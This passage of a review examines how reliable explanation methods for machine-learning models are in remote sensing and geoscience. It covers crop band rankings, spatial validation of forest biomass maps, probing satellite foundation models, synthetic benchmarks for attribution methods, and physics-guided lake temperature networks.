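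Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Explainability*, examined how much a result like this can establish. They trained a network to map crops from Sentinel-2 time series of farmland in four regions of France, using ten spectral bands and the seven crops that were easiest to classify. Its score was 0.913 on a scale where 1 is perfect. (The score divides the area where the predicted and true crop agree by the total area covered by either, and averages this over the crops.)

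The team then ranked the bands with three attribution methods. All three ranked red-edge, near-infrared and short-wave infrared bands near the top. This agrees with the remote sensing literature, and many case studies would have ended their analysis at this point.

For individual crops, however, only two of the three methods, Shapley sampling and occlusion, ranked the bands similarly, with an average correlation of 0.78. GradientSHAP's rankings had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.09 with theirs. When the team hid bands from the trained network by setting their values to zero in the order GradientSHAP ranked them, the network's confidence fell no faster than with a random order. GradientSHAP's list of bands was plausible, but it did badly on this basic test of whether the model relied on those bands. Its results were mixed when the team hid bands in other ways.

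The Shapley ranking passed the hiding test easily, so the team moved to a more practical test of whether the top five bands make a better model than the bottom five. They trained new networks from scratch on each set. They then repeated the whole exercise with a second run of the original network, which had the same code, settings and random seed. Small differences in how the graphics processor carried out the calculations had led the two runs to different solutions of equal accuracy.

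| Bands used to train the new networks | Run A's ranking | Run B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Five highest-ranked | 0.889 | 0.905 |
| Five lowest-ranked | 0.905 | 0.898 |

Using all ten bands gave 0.911 with the same amount of training. Run A's top five bands performed worse than its bottom five, while Run B's top five performed better than its bottom five, although the two top-five lists differed by only one band. Someone choosing bands for a future sensor could therefore have reached opposite conclusions from two equally good runs of the same program.

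The Shapley rankings described each trained network reasonably well, as the hiding test indicated. But a network's reliance on certain bands does not show that those are the bands that distinguish crops. Neighbouring bands measure nearly the same thing, and just three combinations of the ten bands contain 98.4 per cent of the spectral variation, so a network can learn to use one band or its neighbour and do equally well.

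Tahiliani and colleagues tested only one type of network on one dataset, and most sets of five bands performed almost the same. When they repeated the test with all 18 crops in the dataset, the top five bands did slightly better than the bottom five, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Averaging the Shapley values slightly differently also reversed the direction of Run A's result.

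In their review, Höhl and colleagues describe a crop-mapping network that was nearly as accurate when its developers retrained it on only the 15 dates to which it had given the most attention. They take this as confirmation that the attention weights identify the key dates. The evidence would be stronger if retraining on 15 other dates gave clearly worse results, but the review doesn't mention such a comparison.

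### Accurate forest maps for an irrelevant reason

*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) reports a real case of the problem illustrated by the invented elevation proxy in the canopy example. Machine-learning researchers call this problem shortcut learning, which means a model gets the right answers in its data through a pattern that will not hold elsewhere.

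The team wanted to know why two well-known and reportedly accurate maps of tropical forest carbon showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. They could not test the original maps because the underlying data were not public, so they followed the same general approach with their own data. Forest managers in five central African countries had measured 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots. The team used these measurements to calculate biomass, the mass of the trees above ground, in squares one kilometre across, and kept 28,225 squares with reliable data. They then trained a random forest to predict biomass from nine satellite variables and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil.

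They first tested the model in the usual way, dividing the squares at random into ten groups and predicting each group from the other nine. They then grouped the squares into 44 geographical clusters and predicted each cluster from the rest.

| Test | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Geographical clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82 |

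R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass. The model accounted for more than half the variation in the usual test, but in the geographical test it did little better than predicting the same value for every square.

The reason is that nearby forests are alike. Biomass in these data was correlated over distances of up to about 120 kilometres, and a randomly chosen test square nearly always had training squares close by. To measure the effect, the team predicted 1,000 squares one at a time, removing all training data within a chosen distance of each one. R² fell from 0.50 with nothing removed to about 0.15 at 50 kilometres and almost zero beyond 100. The team also excluded test squares whose climate or satellite readings fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar inputs are unlikely to explain the drop.

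Ploton and colleagues then trained a model on only the latitude and longitude of each square, and it performed about as well as the original at every distance. The original model's inputs did not include coordinates, but the team could predict a square's position to within about 25 kilometres from the climate, terrain and satellite variables. The original model could therefore use those variables together to locate a square and estimate its biomass from that of its neighbours.

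An attribution method applied to this model would probably have listed variables such as rainfall, temperature and the length of the dry season, all of which plausibly influence a forest. The list might even have been accurate, because the model did use those variables. An ecologist could then have concluded that the model had learned how climate controls biomass, when most of its apparent skill came from test sites being close to training sites. The model's errors did not reveal the problem either, since they had no obvious spatial pattern in the random test.

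The team exposed the shortcut without an explanation method, using only a fairer test and a deliberately naive baseline model. They did the same for a published global map of soil nematodes, which used 73 predictors and had a reported R² of 0.86. A model that used only coordinates reached 0.80, so there is little reason to trust any ecological interpretation of the predictors.

They think the earlier carbon maps are probably no better than simple interpolation between the measured sites, though they do not say the maps are wrong. Their study used ten-year satellite averages, so a method that follows the seasons might extract more information about biomass.

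### The dispute over how to test a map

*Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) argues for probability sampling, rather than geographical clusters, as the remedy. In probability sampling, researchers choose test sites at random from the whole area of the map. They can then estimate the map's accuracy without bias and without adjusting for the similarity of neighbouring sites.

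The argument is sound, but it does not justify the random test in central Africa. The forest plots lay in logging concessions, with large unsampled areas between them, so picking test squares at random from the plots is very different from picking them at random from the forest. Nowosad and Meyer (2026) report that researchers agree probability sampling is ideal but disagree about what to do when no such sample exists, as is common.

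Someone who uses a map near the measured plots may reasonably care about the score of 0.53, while someone who wants to apply the model to another region should care much more about the 0.14. A single score from geographical clusters can be too pessimistic for a map whose squares mostly lie close to measurements. The most useful result may therefore be the curve of accuracy against distance, which Ploton and colleagues also used to map where their predictions could be expected to work.

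The choice of test affects work beyond the original study. Meyer and Pebesma (2022) point out in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* that researchers often publish such maps as open data, and others use them as inputs for further maps and indicators. A model trained on these maps would then learn from predictions as though they were measurements.

### A fault that an explanation did reveal

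Explanations can expose a shortcut when it is visible to people. Höhl and colleagues describe a network that Beker and co-workers trained to detect ground movement at volcanoes, using simulated images because real examples are scarce. When Beker's team applied the network to real data, heat maps helped them identify patterns that were missing from the simulations and that the network mistook for volcanic movement. They then trained it further on a mixture of simulated and real images that accounted for these patterns, and its detections improved.

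This case is more convincing than most because the heat maps led to a specific diagnosis, and a change based on that diagnosis worked. This success does not prove that the heat maps were accurate in every detail, but they were accurate enough to be useful.

The forest model would have been much harder to diagnose in this way, because its shortcut was spread over 36 plausible variables.

### Physical properties inside satellite foundation models

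Many users now start from a foundation model, which someone else has trained on a huge number of satellite images, mostly without labels, instead of training their own network. The model turns each image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and the user trains a simple predictor on these lists. Explaining the predictor does not help much when nobody knows what the numbers in the embedding mean. *From Physics to Foundation Models* (Yu, Idris and colleagues, 2025) lists physical interpretability among the persistent problems of using such models for retrieval.

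*PiCo* (She, Blake and colleagues, 2026) looked for physical properties in the embeddings. This is rarely possible with field data, because nobody can change the water content of a real forest while keeping everything else constant. The researchers therefore built ten realistic forest scenes with video-game technology and simulated 21,000 satellite images of them with a three-dimensional radiative transfer model. They knew the exact values of seven properties in every image: the chlorophyll, water and dry matter in the leaves, and the canopy's height, density, leaf area index and ground cover.

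They passed these images through three foundation models. For each property they fitted a linear formula

property ≈ w · e + b

where e is the embedding, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of embeddings. Moving an image's embedding along this direction raises the formula's estimate of the property, so the position of a real image along it gives a physical description of what the foundation model has recorded.

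The team checked the directions on simulations of other forests, reconstructed from real sites. Two of the models, OlmoEarth and Prithvi-v2, take infrared bands as well as visible light, and their directions for dry matter and water still followed the true values, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.82. DINOv3-Sat takes only red, green and blue, and its correlation for dry matter was about zero. This agrees with the physics, because dry matter and water absorb mainly in the short-wave infrared.

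The team therefore predicted that models limited to visible light would have particular trouble with dry vegetation and bare ground, which differ in dry matter but have similar visible colours. They tested this on 1,472 field measurements from Australia. When they replaced the infrared channels of OlmoEarth and Prithvi-v2 with constant average values, R² fell by 19 to 21 per cent for dry vegetation and bare ground, but by only 11 and 6 per cent for green vegetation.

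Unlike most of the case studies so far, this one includes a prediction that could have failed, so it is good evidence that the directions mean something. It is less impressive as a demonstration of the method's power, because a remote sensing expert could have made the same prediction from the list of input bands. The probing was more informative about the two models with infrared inputs, because a model that receives a band does not necessarily encode the information available from it.

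The team also asked which properties matter when a predictor classifies German forests. They replaced each embedding with its seven physical positions and trained a new classifier on these alone. It kept about 93 per cent of the original accuracy for distinguishing broadleaf forest, conifers and cleared land, and 70 to 83 per cent for distinguishing species. The physical properties therefore seem to contain most of the information needed for the coarse task, but noticeably less of the information needed to tell species apart.

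SHAP scores for the new classifiers differed between the foundation models. To recognise cleared land, the classifier built on OlmoEarth relied most on leaf area, and the one built on Prithvi-v2 relied most on chlorophyll. To separate oak from beech, the OlmoEarth classifier relied most on water and the Prithvi-v2 classifier on chlorophyll. Both accounts make ecological sense, so a user cannot use plausibility to determine which one applies to a given model. The scores also describe only the new classifiers, so a user who keeps the full embedding for its better accuracy gets only an approximate explanation of it.

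She and her colleagues report that both models placed spruce lowest of all the conifers along the direction for leaf area, which did not make sense because foresters usually find more leaf area in spruce stands than in pine stands. In the simulations, forests with more leaves reflected more near-infrared light, but the real spruce stands reflected only 17.9 per cent of it, compared with 23 to 25 per cent for the other conifers. Earlier studies had found that dense spruce crowns shade themselves, which would make a leafy forest look dark.

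If so, the direction tracked something closer to infrared brightness than to leaf area, and its label from the simulations was wrong for spruce. The team noticed the problem only because they knew what to expect of spruce. Their explanation is reasonable, but confirming it would take measurements of leaf area and shading in the same stands.

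## Experiments that test explanation methods against known answers

In most of the satellite case studies, the researchers didn't know what a correct explanation would look like, so they judged explanations by plausibility. A few groups have avoided this by writing down a function, generating training data from it, training a network on the data and checking whether an explanation of the network agrees with the function. These tests need to define exactly what each method calculates, because methods that seem to disagree are often calculating different things.

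### Formulas for sensitivity and attribution

Let f be the model and x its list of d inputs, of which x(i) is one. Sensitivity, which computer scientists often call saliency, is the slope of the output with respect to that input:

saliency of i = ∂f/∂x(i)

Its units are those of the output divided by those of the input, such as millimetres of rain per degree. An attribution is in the units of the output alone. The simplest one multiplies the slope by the value of the input:

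input times gradient of i = x(i) × ∂f/∂x(i)

Multiplying an input by the model's gradient gives exactly what that input adds to the output if the model is linear and has no constant term. The result can be badly wrong for a curved function, because the slope at the current state may not hold all the way back to zero.

Integrated gradients corrects for this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline, x′, to the actual input:

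integrated gradients of i = (x(i) − x′(i)) × average of ∂f/∂x(i) along the line

These attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two predictions.

Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Let S be any set of inputs that leaves out i, and let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. Then

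Shapley value of i = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket weights the sets so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally. With 458 inputs, the number of sets S has 138 digits, so software such as Deep SHAP uses approximations.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, until the whole prediction is spread over the inputs. The user chooses the rule for this division. The z rule counts both positive and negative contributions. In networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, it gives the same result as input times gradient. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule counts only positive contributions. A composite rule uses alpha-1-beta-0 in the layers that scan an image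 for patterns and the z rule in the layers after them.

### A function with two inputs

Take the function f(a, b) = 2a + b², with a = 0.1 and b = 3. The output is 9.2.

| Method | a | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 2 | 6 | – |
| Input times gradient | 0.2 | 18 | 18.2 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.2 | 9 | 9.2 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 2.9) | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

The sensitivities measure how the output would change if a or b changed slightly. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero explains why the output is 9.2 rather than 0, its value when both inputs are zero. With the other baseline, a = 0 and b = 2.9, it explains why the output is 9.2 rather than 8.41. This change of baseline reduces b's share of the attribution from 98 per cent to 75 per cent, although the function and the input are the same.

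If the user wants contributions that add up to the output, input times gradient is the only one of these methods that is wrong. It multiplies the slope of b² at 3, which is 6, by the whole distance from 0, but the average slope over that distance is only 3.

Shapley values agree with integrated gradients here because the function is a sum of separate terms. They can differ when inputs interact. For f(a, b) = a × b² at a = 1 and b = 1, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives a third of the output to a and two thirds to b, while Shapley values give each half. Neither division is more correct, since the output is zero unless both inputs are nonzero.

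### Synthetic sea temperatures

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a test of this kind to resemble a climate problem. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid cells, and gave the cells the same correlations as real monthly observations. Each value was a departure from the seasonal average. They then calculated an invented regional climate quantity from each map:

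F(x) = C1(x1) + C2(x2) + ... + C458(x458)

Each C is a line with several bends, so the response can differ between warm and cold water, as real responses to El Niño and La Niña do. Each C is zero when the temperature is average. F is the sum of the C's, so the true contribution of a cell is the value of its C.

A network with six hidden layers learned F from 900,000 of the maps and accounted for just over 99 per cent of the variation in F across the other 100,000. The team explained the network's predictions for those 100,000 maps and correlated each explanation with the true contributions. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, the z rule and occlusion (setting one cell at a time to zero) all had an average correlation of about 0.8.

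Saliency maps scored almost zero on average against the known contributions. Saliency is not designed to measure contributions, so the low score is not a fault in the method. But a researcher who reads a saliency map as a map of contributions would, on this evidence, do little better than with random numbers.

The positive-only rule failed. It gives every input the same sign as the prediction, and it highlighted important cells whether they raised or lowered the prediction. In one example, the Atlantic lowered the prediction, but the rule marked the whole ocean as raising it. Even when the team ignored signs, the rule's results matched the known answers less closely than the z rule's did.

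The scores depend on the network as well as the explanation method. The team also fitted a linear regression to the same data, but it accounted for only 65 per cent of the variation. Its attributions had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth. Input times gradient is essentially exact for a linear model, so the shortfall comes from what the regression failed to learn. Some of the gap between 0.8 and 1 may likewise come from what the network failed to learn, but the correlation alone is not enough to determine how much.

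### Circles, squares and the meaning of zero

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) set a second test for convolutional networks, which scan images for local patterns, in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. They made 500,000 small images containing circular and square frames and trained a network to decide which shape covered more pixels. Its accuracy was slightly above 99 per cent. When the network answers "squares", every pixel in a square frame supports the answer, every pixel in a circular frame counts against it, and the background is irrelevant.

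| Method | Sea temperatures: average correlation with the truth | Shapes: correlation in example images |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient and z rule | about 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Positive-only rule | below the z rule | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Composite rule | not tested | 0.8 to 0.9 |

Gradient-based methods did worse here partly because of gradient shattering. As a network gets deeper, its gradients at neighbouring pixels become less alike, until a map of them looks like random noise. The composite rule avoids most of this problem and still distinguishes positive from negative contributions.

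The team then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that all its predictions stayed the same. The frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. The explanations from input times gradient, integrated gradients and most of the relevance rules changed completely. They now marked the edges of the frames and assigned no importance to the interiors. Deep SHAP's explanation hardly changed.

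Geoscientists make a similar shift when they convert temperatures from Celsius to kelvins. When the air is at 0 °C, input times gradient attributes none of a prediction to temperature. If someone rewrites the same model to use kelvins, the physics and the predictions stay the same, but the temperature input becomes 273.15 and the method may attribute a very large share of the prediction to it.

Mamalakis and colleagues call this fault "ignorant to zero input". With integrated gradients, it comes from the choice of baseline. The team left the baseline at zero when they shifted the images, so it no longer represented an empty picture. Moving the baseline to −1 as well would have restored the original explanation. This fix isn't available for input times gradient, which has no adjustable baseline.

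The team also explained the predictions of a deeper network that counted atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) in simulated weather maps and was right 62 per cent of the time. The true contributions are unknown here, but the slope-based explanations were too noisy to draw any conclusion from. The composite rule and Deep SHAP more clearly highlighted the winds associated with the rivers.

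They advise applying many methods and interpreting the results together. This is sensible, but agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Input times gradient and the z rule are the same calculation in ReLU networks, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

### Four baselines for one prediction

A third experiment, in *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), shows how much the baseline matters in a realistic climate task. It used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. The simulations had the same greenhouse gases and other external influences but different natural fluctuations. A small network received the temperature map for one year of one simulation and estimated that year's global temperature averaged over all 80 simulations. To do this well, it had to ignore fluctuations such as El Niño. Its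 average error was 0.068 °C.

For one simulated map of 2022, the network's estimate was 15.4 °C. The team explained this single number with four baselines.

| Baseline | Network's estimate for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
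| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. If a researcher had used the zero baseline for one and 1850–1880 for the other, the maps would have been very different, and the researcher might have blamed the methods. Mamalakis and colleagues report that geoscience papers typically did not discuss the baseline.

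The zero baseline, a common default, is a poor choice for most questions about climate change. It represents a planet at 0 °C everywhere, which never appeared in the training data, and explanations that use it mainly show that the tropics are warm. The Himalayas matter a great deal when the baseline is 1850–1880 but hardly at all when it is zero.

The simulated year 2025 had a strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific, and the explanation did not highlight it. This suggests that the network had learned to discount El Niño, as the task required.

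The team also describe the comparison with 1850–1880 as showing which regions "made 2022 warmer". That wording could mislead, because the map shows which regions the network used as evidence, not where the warming took place. The high latitudes had warmed strongly in the simulation but got almost no share of the difference, probably because temperatures there fluctuate too much to be reliable evidence of the global trend.

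### The Lorenz-63 equations as a reference

In the sea-temperature test, each cell acted on its own. The real atmosphere has interactions and feedbacks, and so does the Lorenz-63 system that Higgs and colleagues used. With the standard settings, its equations are

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Edward Lorenz derived his equations from a model of fluid moving between a warm lower surface and a cool upper one. Because the variables multiply one another, there is no single correct way to divide a forecast among them. The neural network had three hidden layers and predicted the system's state 0.25 time units ahead, with an R² of 0.9999.

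The true sensitivities follow from the equations. Suppose someone nudges the starting state by tiny amounts δx, δy and δz. The nudge then evolves according to

d(δx)/dt = 10(δy − δx)

d(δy)/dt = (28 − z)δx − δy − xδz

d(δz)/dt = yδx + xδy − (8/3)δz

Meteorologists call this the tangent-linear model. Running it for 0.25 time units with a nudge to each variable in turn gives nine sensitivities, one for each pair of input and output. Higgs and colleagues compared the network's saliency with these sensitivities, which were computed without the network. They then put the same sensitivities into the formulas for input times gradient and integrated gradients to get references for those attributions, again without using the network.

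The experiment covered seven methods at 500 points. Except for the positive-only rule, the sizes of each method's values had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built for its own family. Correlations with a reference for another family were only 0.19 to 0.33. Someone who graded Shapley values against the true sensitivities would therefore have judged them poor, even though they were good estimates of a different quantity.

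The high scores result partly from the test's design, since each reference uses the same formula as the methods it is meant to match. They are also evidence that the network's slopes were close to the physical ones over most of the system. The low scores are more informative because they came from the same network and the same equations.

Agreement on signs was a much weaker test, because methods matched the signs in the other family's reference 65 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 90 to 100 per cent for their own. Discarding the signs is still a mistake, because it can make different methods look more alike. Saliency and the input-times-gradient family were almost uncorrelated when the signs were kept, but their correlations rose to as much as 0.35 when the signs were dropped. Adding up magnitudes over all the outputs also hid that y mattered mostly through its effect on the future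 value of z.

The baseline had the same kind of effect as in the climate experiment. With the average state as the baseline, integrated gradients treated the system's two lobes about equally. With a state at the far edge of the left lobe as the baseline, importance was nearly zero close to that state and grew towards the right lobe. Shapley values looked much like saliency when the baseline consisted of real states near the current one. The two-input function shows why. With a baseline of 2.9, b contributes 0.59 over a distance of 0.1, which is 5.9 per unit and almost equal to its sensitivity of 6.

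The attributions, like the sensitivities, matched the physics worst inside the lobes, where the network's forecasts tended to be best. At each point, Higgs and colleagues calculated the ratio of the strongest to the weakest growth of a small nudge. This ratio is high in the unstable corridor between the lobes. As it rose, six of the seven methods came closer to their own reference, with rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80 between the ratio and the explanation error. Forecast errors also rose with the ratio, so better forecasts do not explain the closer match to the physics in the corridor.

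The link with forecast error was weak (rank correlation 0.23), so the pattern has many exceptions. It may also come partly from how explanation error was measured. The measure compares the overall direction of the nine values, and an error of the same size changes that direction less when the true values are large. Neither point changes the main finding that a model can make near-perfect forecasts and still have wrong responses.

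### Correlated inputs

Suppose that two neighbouring grid cells, a and b, always have the same temperature, and that a network has to predict twice that temperature. It could learn any of these formulas:

| Formula | Sensitivity to a | Sensitivity to b | Effect of raising both by one degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2b | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 101a − 99b | 101 | −99 | 2 |

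All four networks predict perfectly, and all four explanations are true. No test on similar data could distinguish between the networks, but a scientist who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which cell matters.

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, studied this with the sea-temperature benchmark. They made versions with increasingly strong correlations between cells and trained several networks on each. Strong correlation could greatly increase the differences between the networks' attributions. Their results suggest that this was mainly because the networks had learned different things, rather than because the explanation methods had become less accurate.

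This suggests that when the true answer is unknown, researchers can train the same network several times and check whether the explanations agree. If they don't, an explanation of one network may still help debug that network, but it is poor evidence about the Earth. The two crop-mapping runs that ranked the bands differently are a small example.

Correlation between inputs can also make explanation methods less accurate. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that the performance of LIME, which fits a simple regression around one prediction, fell by as much as 90 per cent when the correlation reached 0.99.

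When the inputs are a short list of named variables, researchers can drop some of the correlated ones. Higgs and colleagues describe a study of monsoon storms in which Hunt and Turner dropped inputs until every pair had a correlation below 0.5. Dropping inputs does not work for maps, because removing grid cells destroys the spatial patterns that the network depends on. Krell and colleagues instead calculated attributions for blocks of neighbouring cells, called superpixels, and these attributions varied much less between networks. The last column of the table shows why, with a combined effect of 2 in every case.

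Grouping cells can also hide their importance. A network that detects a weather front might use the temperature difference a − b between two cells. Raising both temperatures by the same amount doesn't change this difference, so the group would seem not to matter. The right group size depends on what the network has learned, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

In *Aggregating XAI methods for insights into geoscience models*, Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023) explained FogNet, a network that predicts coastal fog, using several ways of grouping its inputs. The explanations could give opposite accounts of the network's behaviour. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* argues that explanations based on different groupings answer different questions about the network, and recommends comparing them. With help from meteorologists, the FogNet team found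 that the network relied on patterns typical of the most common type of fog when predicting every type. This diagnosis is useful and testable, but there was no known answer to check it against.

### Physically impossible inputs

Many explanation methods hide or change one input without changing the others. With atmospheric data, this often creates a physically impossible state. Suppose the air between the 850 and 500 hectopascal levels is 6 °C warmer than average, which makes the layer about 90 metres thicker. If a method resets the temperature to its average but leaves the heights of the two levels unchanged, the layer is about 90 metres too thick for its temperature. The network's training data contained nothing like this, so its response may be very weak evidence of how it handles real weather.

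Shapley values need many mixtures of inputs. Integrated gradients creates mixtures by interpolating between two inputs, so the point halfway between two weather maps may contain two half-strength storms where the real atmosphere would have one. Higgs and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured how much these unrealistic inputs distort explanations of realistic Earth-system models.

As a remedy, SciPy's *Physical XAI* (2025), a conference talk from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, proposed changing related variables together, each relative to its own usual range. The center's team applied its methods to AI weather models and to a model that predicts the type of winter precipitation. Changing variables together avoids the worst combinations, but it does not guarantee a physically possible state. In the example above, that would require the temperature and the heights to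 change by exactly the right amounts.

### Scores for explanations without a known answer

For most real problems, researchers don't know the true contribution of each input, so they can't check explanations against it. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, doubt that a single true explanation exists even in principle, because each method defines importance mathematically in its own way. The Lorenz-63 results support this view. Bommer and colleagues instead propose evaluating explanations with the five measures described earlier, which they call faithfulness, robustness, randomisation, complexity (conciseness) and localisation (highlighting a chosen region).

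They tested the idea on networks that look at a simulated map of annual temperatures and identify the decade. One was a fully connected network and the other a convolutional one. For each property, they compared the explanation with random numbers:

skill = (score − random score) / (perfect score − random score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, and a skill of 0 is no better than random.

Bommer and colleagues tested faithfulness by hiding the inputs marked as important. Input times gradient, integrated gradients and the z rule did best for the fully connected network, with skills of up to about 0.6. Saliency and its variants did worse. The team notes that this is to be expected, because hiding an input tests its contribution, which saliency does not measure.

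Saliency and its variants did best on randomisation, the test that scrambles the network's weights. No method did best on every property, and several rankings changed with the type of network.

All nine methods had skill scores between 0.85 and 0.93 for robustness to tiny changes in the input of the fully connected network, so robustness did not help to choose between them.

To test localisation, the team chose the North Atlantic, where a patch of cooling is a known feature of climate change. In the comparison of the two networks, no method had a localisation skill above 0.33, and the team suggest that they may have chosen the region badly. The measure is hard to interpret because a low score can mean that the explanation is wrong, that the network did not use the region or that the scientist's expectation was mistaken.

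The researchers eventually chose the z rule for the fully connected network and concluded from the resulting map for 2068 that the network depended heavily on the North Atlantic. Deep SHAP had given some areas the opposite sign for the same prediction. Both methods used an all-zero map as the baseline, which represents the average climate in these standardised data, so the choice of baseline does not explain the disagreement. Before drawing a conclusion about the Atlantic, it would be worth replacing the cooling patch with realistic temperatures from another simulation and checking whether the predicted decade changed.

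The scores also conflict in part with the earlier benchmark, where the composite rule agreed best with the truth for circles and squares. Here, the rule's explanations of the convolutional network were simpler and more stable but less faithful. The tasks and measures both differed, so a good result for one network is weak evidence about another.

### Robustness near a threshold

Robustness sounds desirable, but near a threshold it can penalise a correct explanation. Suppose that a glacier loses 5 millimetres of ice a day for every degree above freezing and none below it:

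melt = 5 × max(0, T)

The sensitivity is 0 at −0.1 °C and 5 at +0.1 °C. A common measure of robustness divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, with lower values being better. Here it gives 5 / 0.2 = 25. For temperatures of −0.01 and +0.01 °C it gives 250, and it grows without limit as the two temperatures approach freezing, even though the explanation is exactly right in every case.

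A method that averaged the sensitivity over a range of temperatures would get a better score by blurring the melting point. This might be reasonable if the thermometer is only accurate to within 1 °C, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model has learned when ice melts. The score also depends on the type of explanation. An attribution from a baseline of 0 °C would change only from 0 to 0.5 millimetres between −0.1 and +0.1 °C, so it would look much more stable than the sensitivity.

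Higgs and colleagues raise this objection for tipping points and other regimes where small changes have large effects. In the corridor between the lobes of the Lorenz system, an explanation that never changed abruptly would be suspect. Robustness is a better test in calm conditions, where neither the physics nor the prediction should change much.

### Known answers and real weather

All the exact answers come from simple systems. The sea-temperature function has 458 inputs that don't interact. Lorenz-63, which Higgs and colleagues call "a best case", includes interactions but has only three variables. For a full weather model, researchers can compare its sensitivities with those of a physical model, but the physical model is itself an approximation.

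The simple tests are therefore more useful for ruling out methods than for confirming that they work. If the positive-only rule fails to distinguish helpful from harmful contributions in a plain sum, we have little reason to trust its signs in a model of the atmosphere. But input times gradient did well on the sea temperatures and produced mostly noise for the atmospheric rivers, so passing a simple test does not guarantee that a method will work on another problem.

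Researchers can narrow the gap by building a benchmark that resembles their own problem. The procedure Mamalakis and colleagues used for sea temperatures works for any grid, any set of correlations and many types of network. To test explanations of a rainfall model, for example, researchers could keep its inputs and architecture, replace the observed rainfall with an invented function of those inputs, and retrain the model. An explanation method that cannot recover the invented function is unlikely to do better with the real one.

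## Training experiments that build physical laws into models

An explanation method can only describe what a model has already learned. Some researchers try to control what the model learns by penalising violations of a physical law during training, designing the network so that it cannot break the law, or using a physical equation for part of the calculation. They then compare the result with an ordinary network. These comparisons mostly measure how accurate the predictions are and how well they obey the law. Whether the predictions are also easier to explain depends on the design.

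### A penalty for dense water above light water

Lake temperature is a common test problem for soft constraints because one simple rule applies to every lake. Fresh water is densest at about 4 °C, and denser water sinks, so density should never fall with depth. *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)* (Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues, 2017) used this rule to train a small network that predicts a lake's temperature from depth, date and weather.

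A standard formula converts a temperature Y, in degrees Celsius, into a density ρ, in kilograms per cubic metre:

ρ = 1000 × [1 − (Y + 288.9414) × (Y − 3.9863)² / (508929.2 × (Y + 68.12963))]

For each pair of neighbouring depths, the violation is the amount by which the upper water is denser than the lower water, or zero if it is not denser. The penalty is the average violation:

penalty = average of max(0, ρ(upper) − ρ(lower))

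Training then minimises

prediction error + λ × penalty

plus a term that discourages large weights in the network. The number λ sets how much a violation counts compared with an inaccurate temperature.

Suppose the network predicts these temperatures for one day:

| Depth | Predicted temperature | Density | Violation with the next depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 15 °C | 999.13 | 0 |
| 8 m | 12 °C | 999.53 | 0.12 |
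| 10 m | 13 °C | 999.41 | – |

The penalty for this profile is (0 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.06. Training can reduce it by raising the prediction at 8 metres or lowering the one at 10 metres. The measurements are needed to determine which prediction is wrong, because the penalty alone cannot identify it.

The rule uses density because temperature alone would give the wrong answer in winter, when water at 1 °C can float on water at 4 °C.

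The penalty needs no measured temperatures, so the team could compute it for nearly 300,000 combinations of depth and date at Mille Lacs, a lake in Minnesota where they had 7,072 measurements. They trained on 3,000 measurements from Mille Lacs and 3,000 from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, and tested on a separate period.

| Model | Mille Lacs: typical error | Mille Lacs: dates with a violation | Mendota: typical error |
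|---|---|---|---|
| Physical lake model | 1.69 °C | almost none | 2.77 °C |
| Ordinary network | 1.18 °C | about 73% | 2.07 °C |
| Network with the physical model's estimate as an extra input | below 1.18 °C | about 72% | 1.93 °C |
| The same network with the penalty | 0.73 °C | almost none | 1.79 °C |

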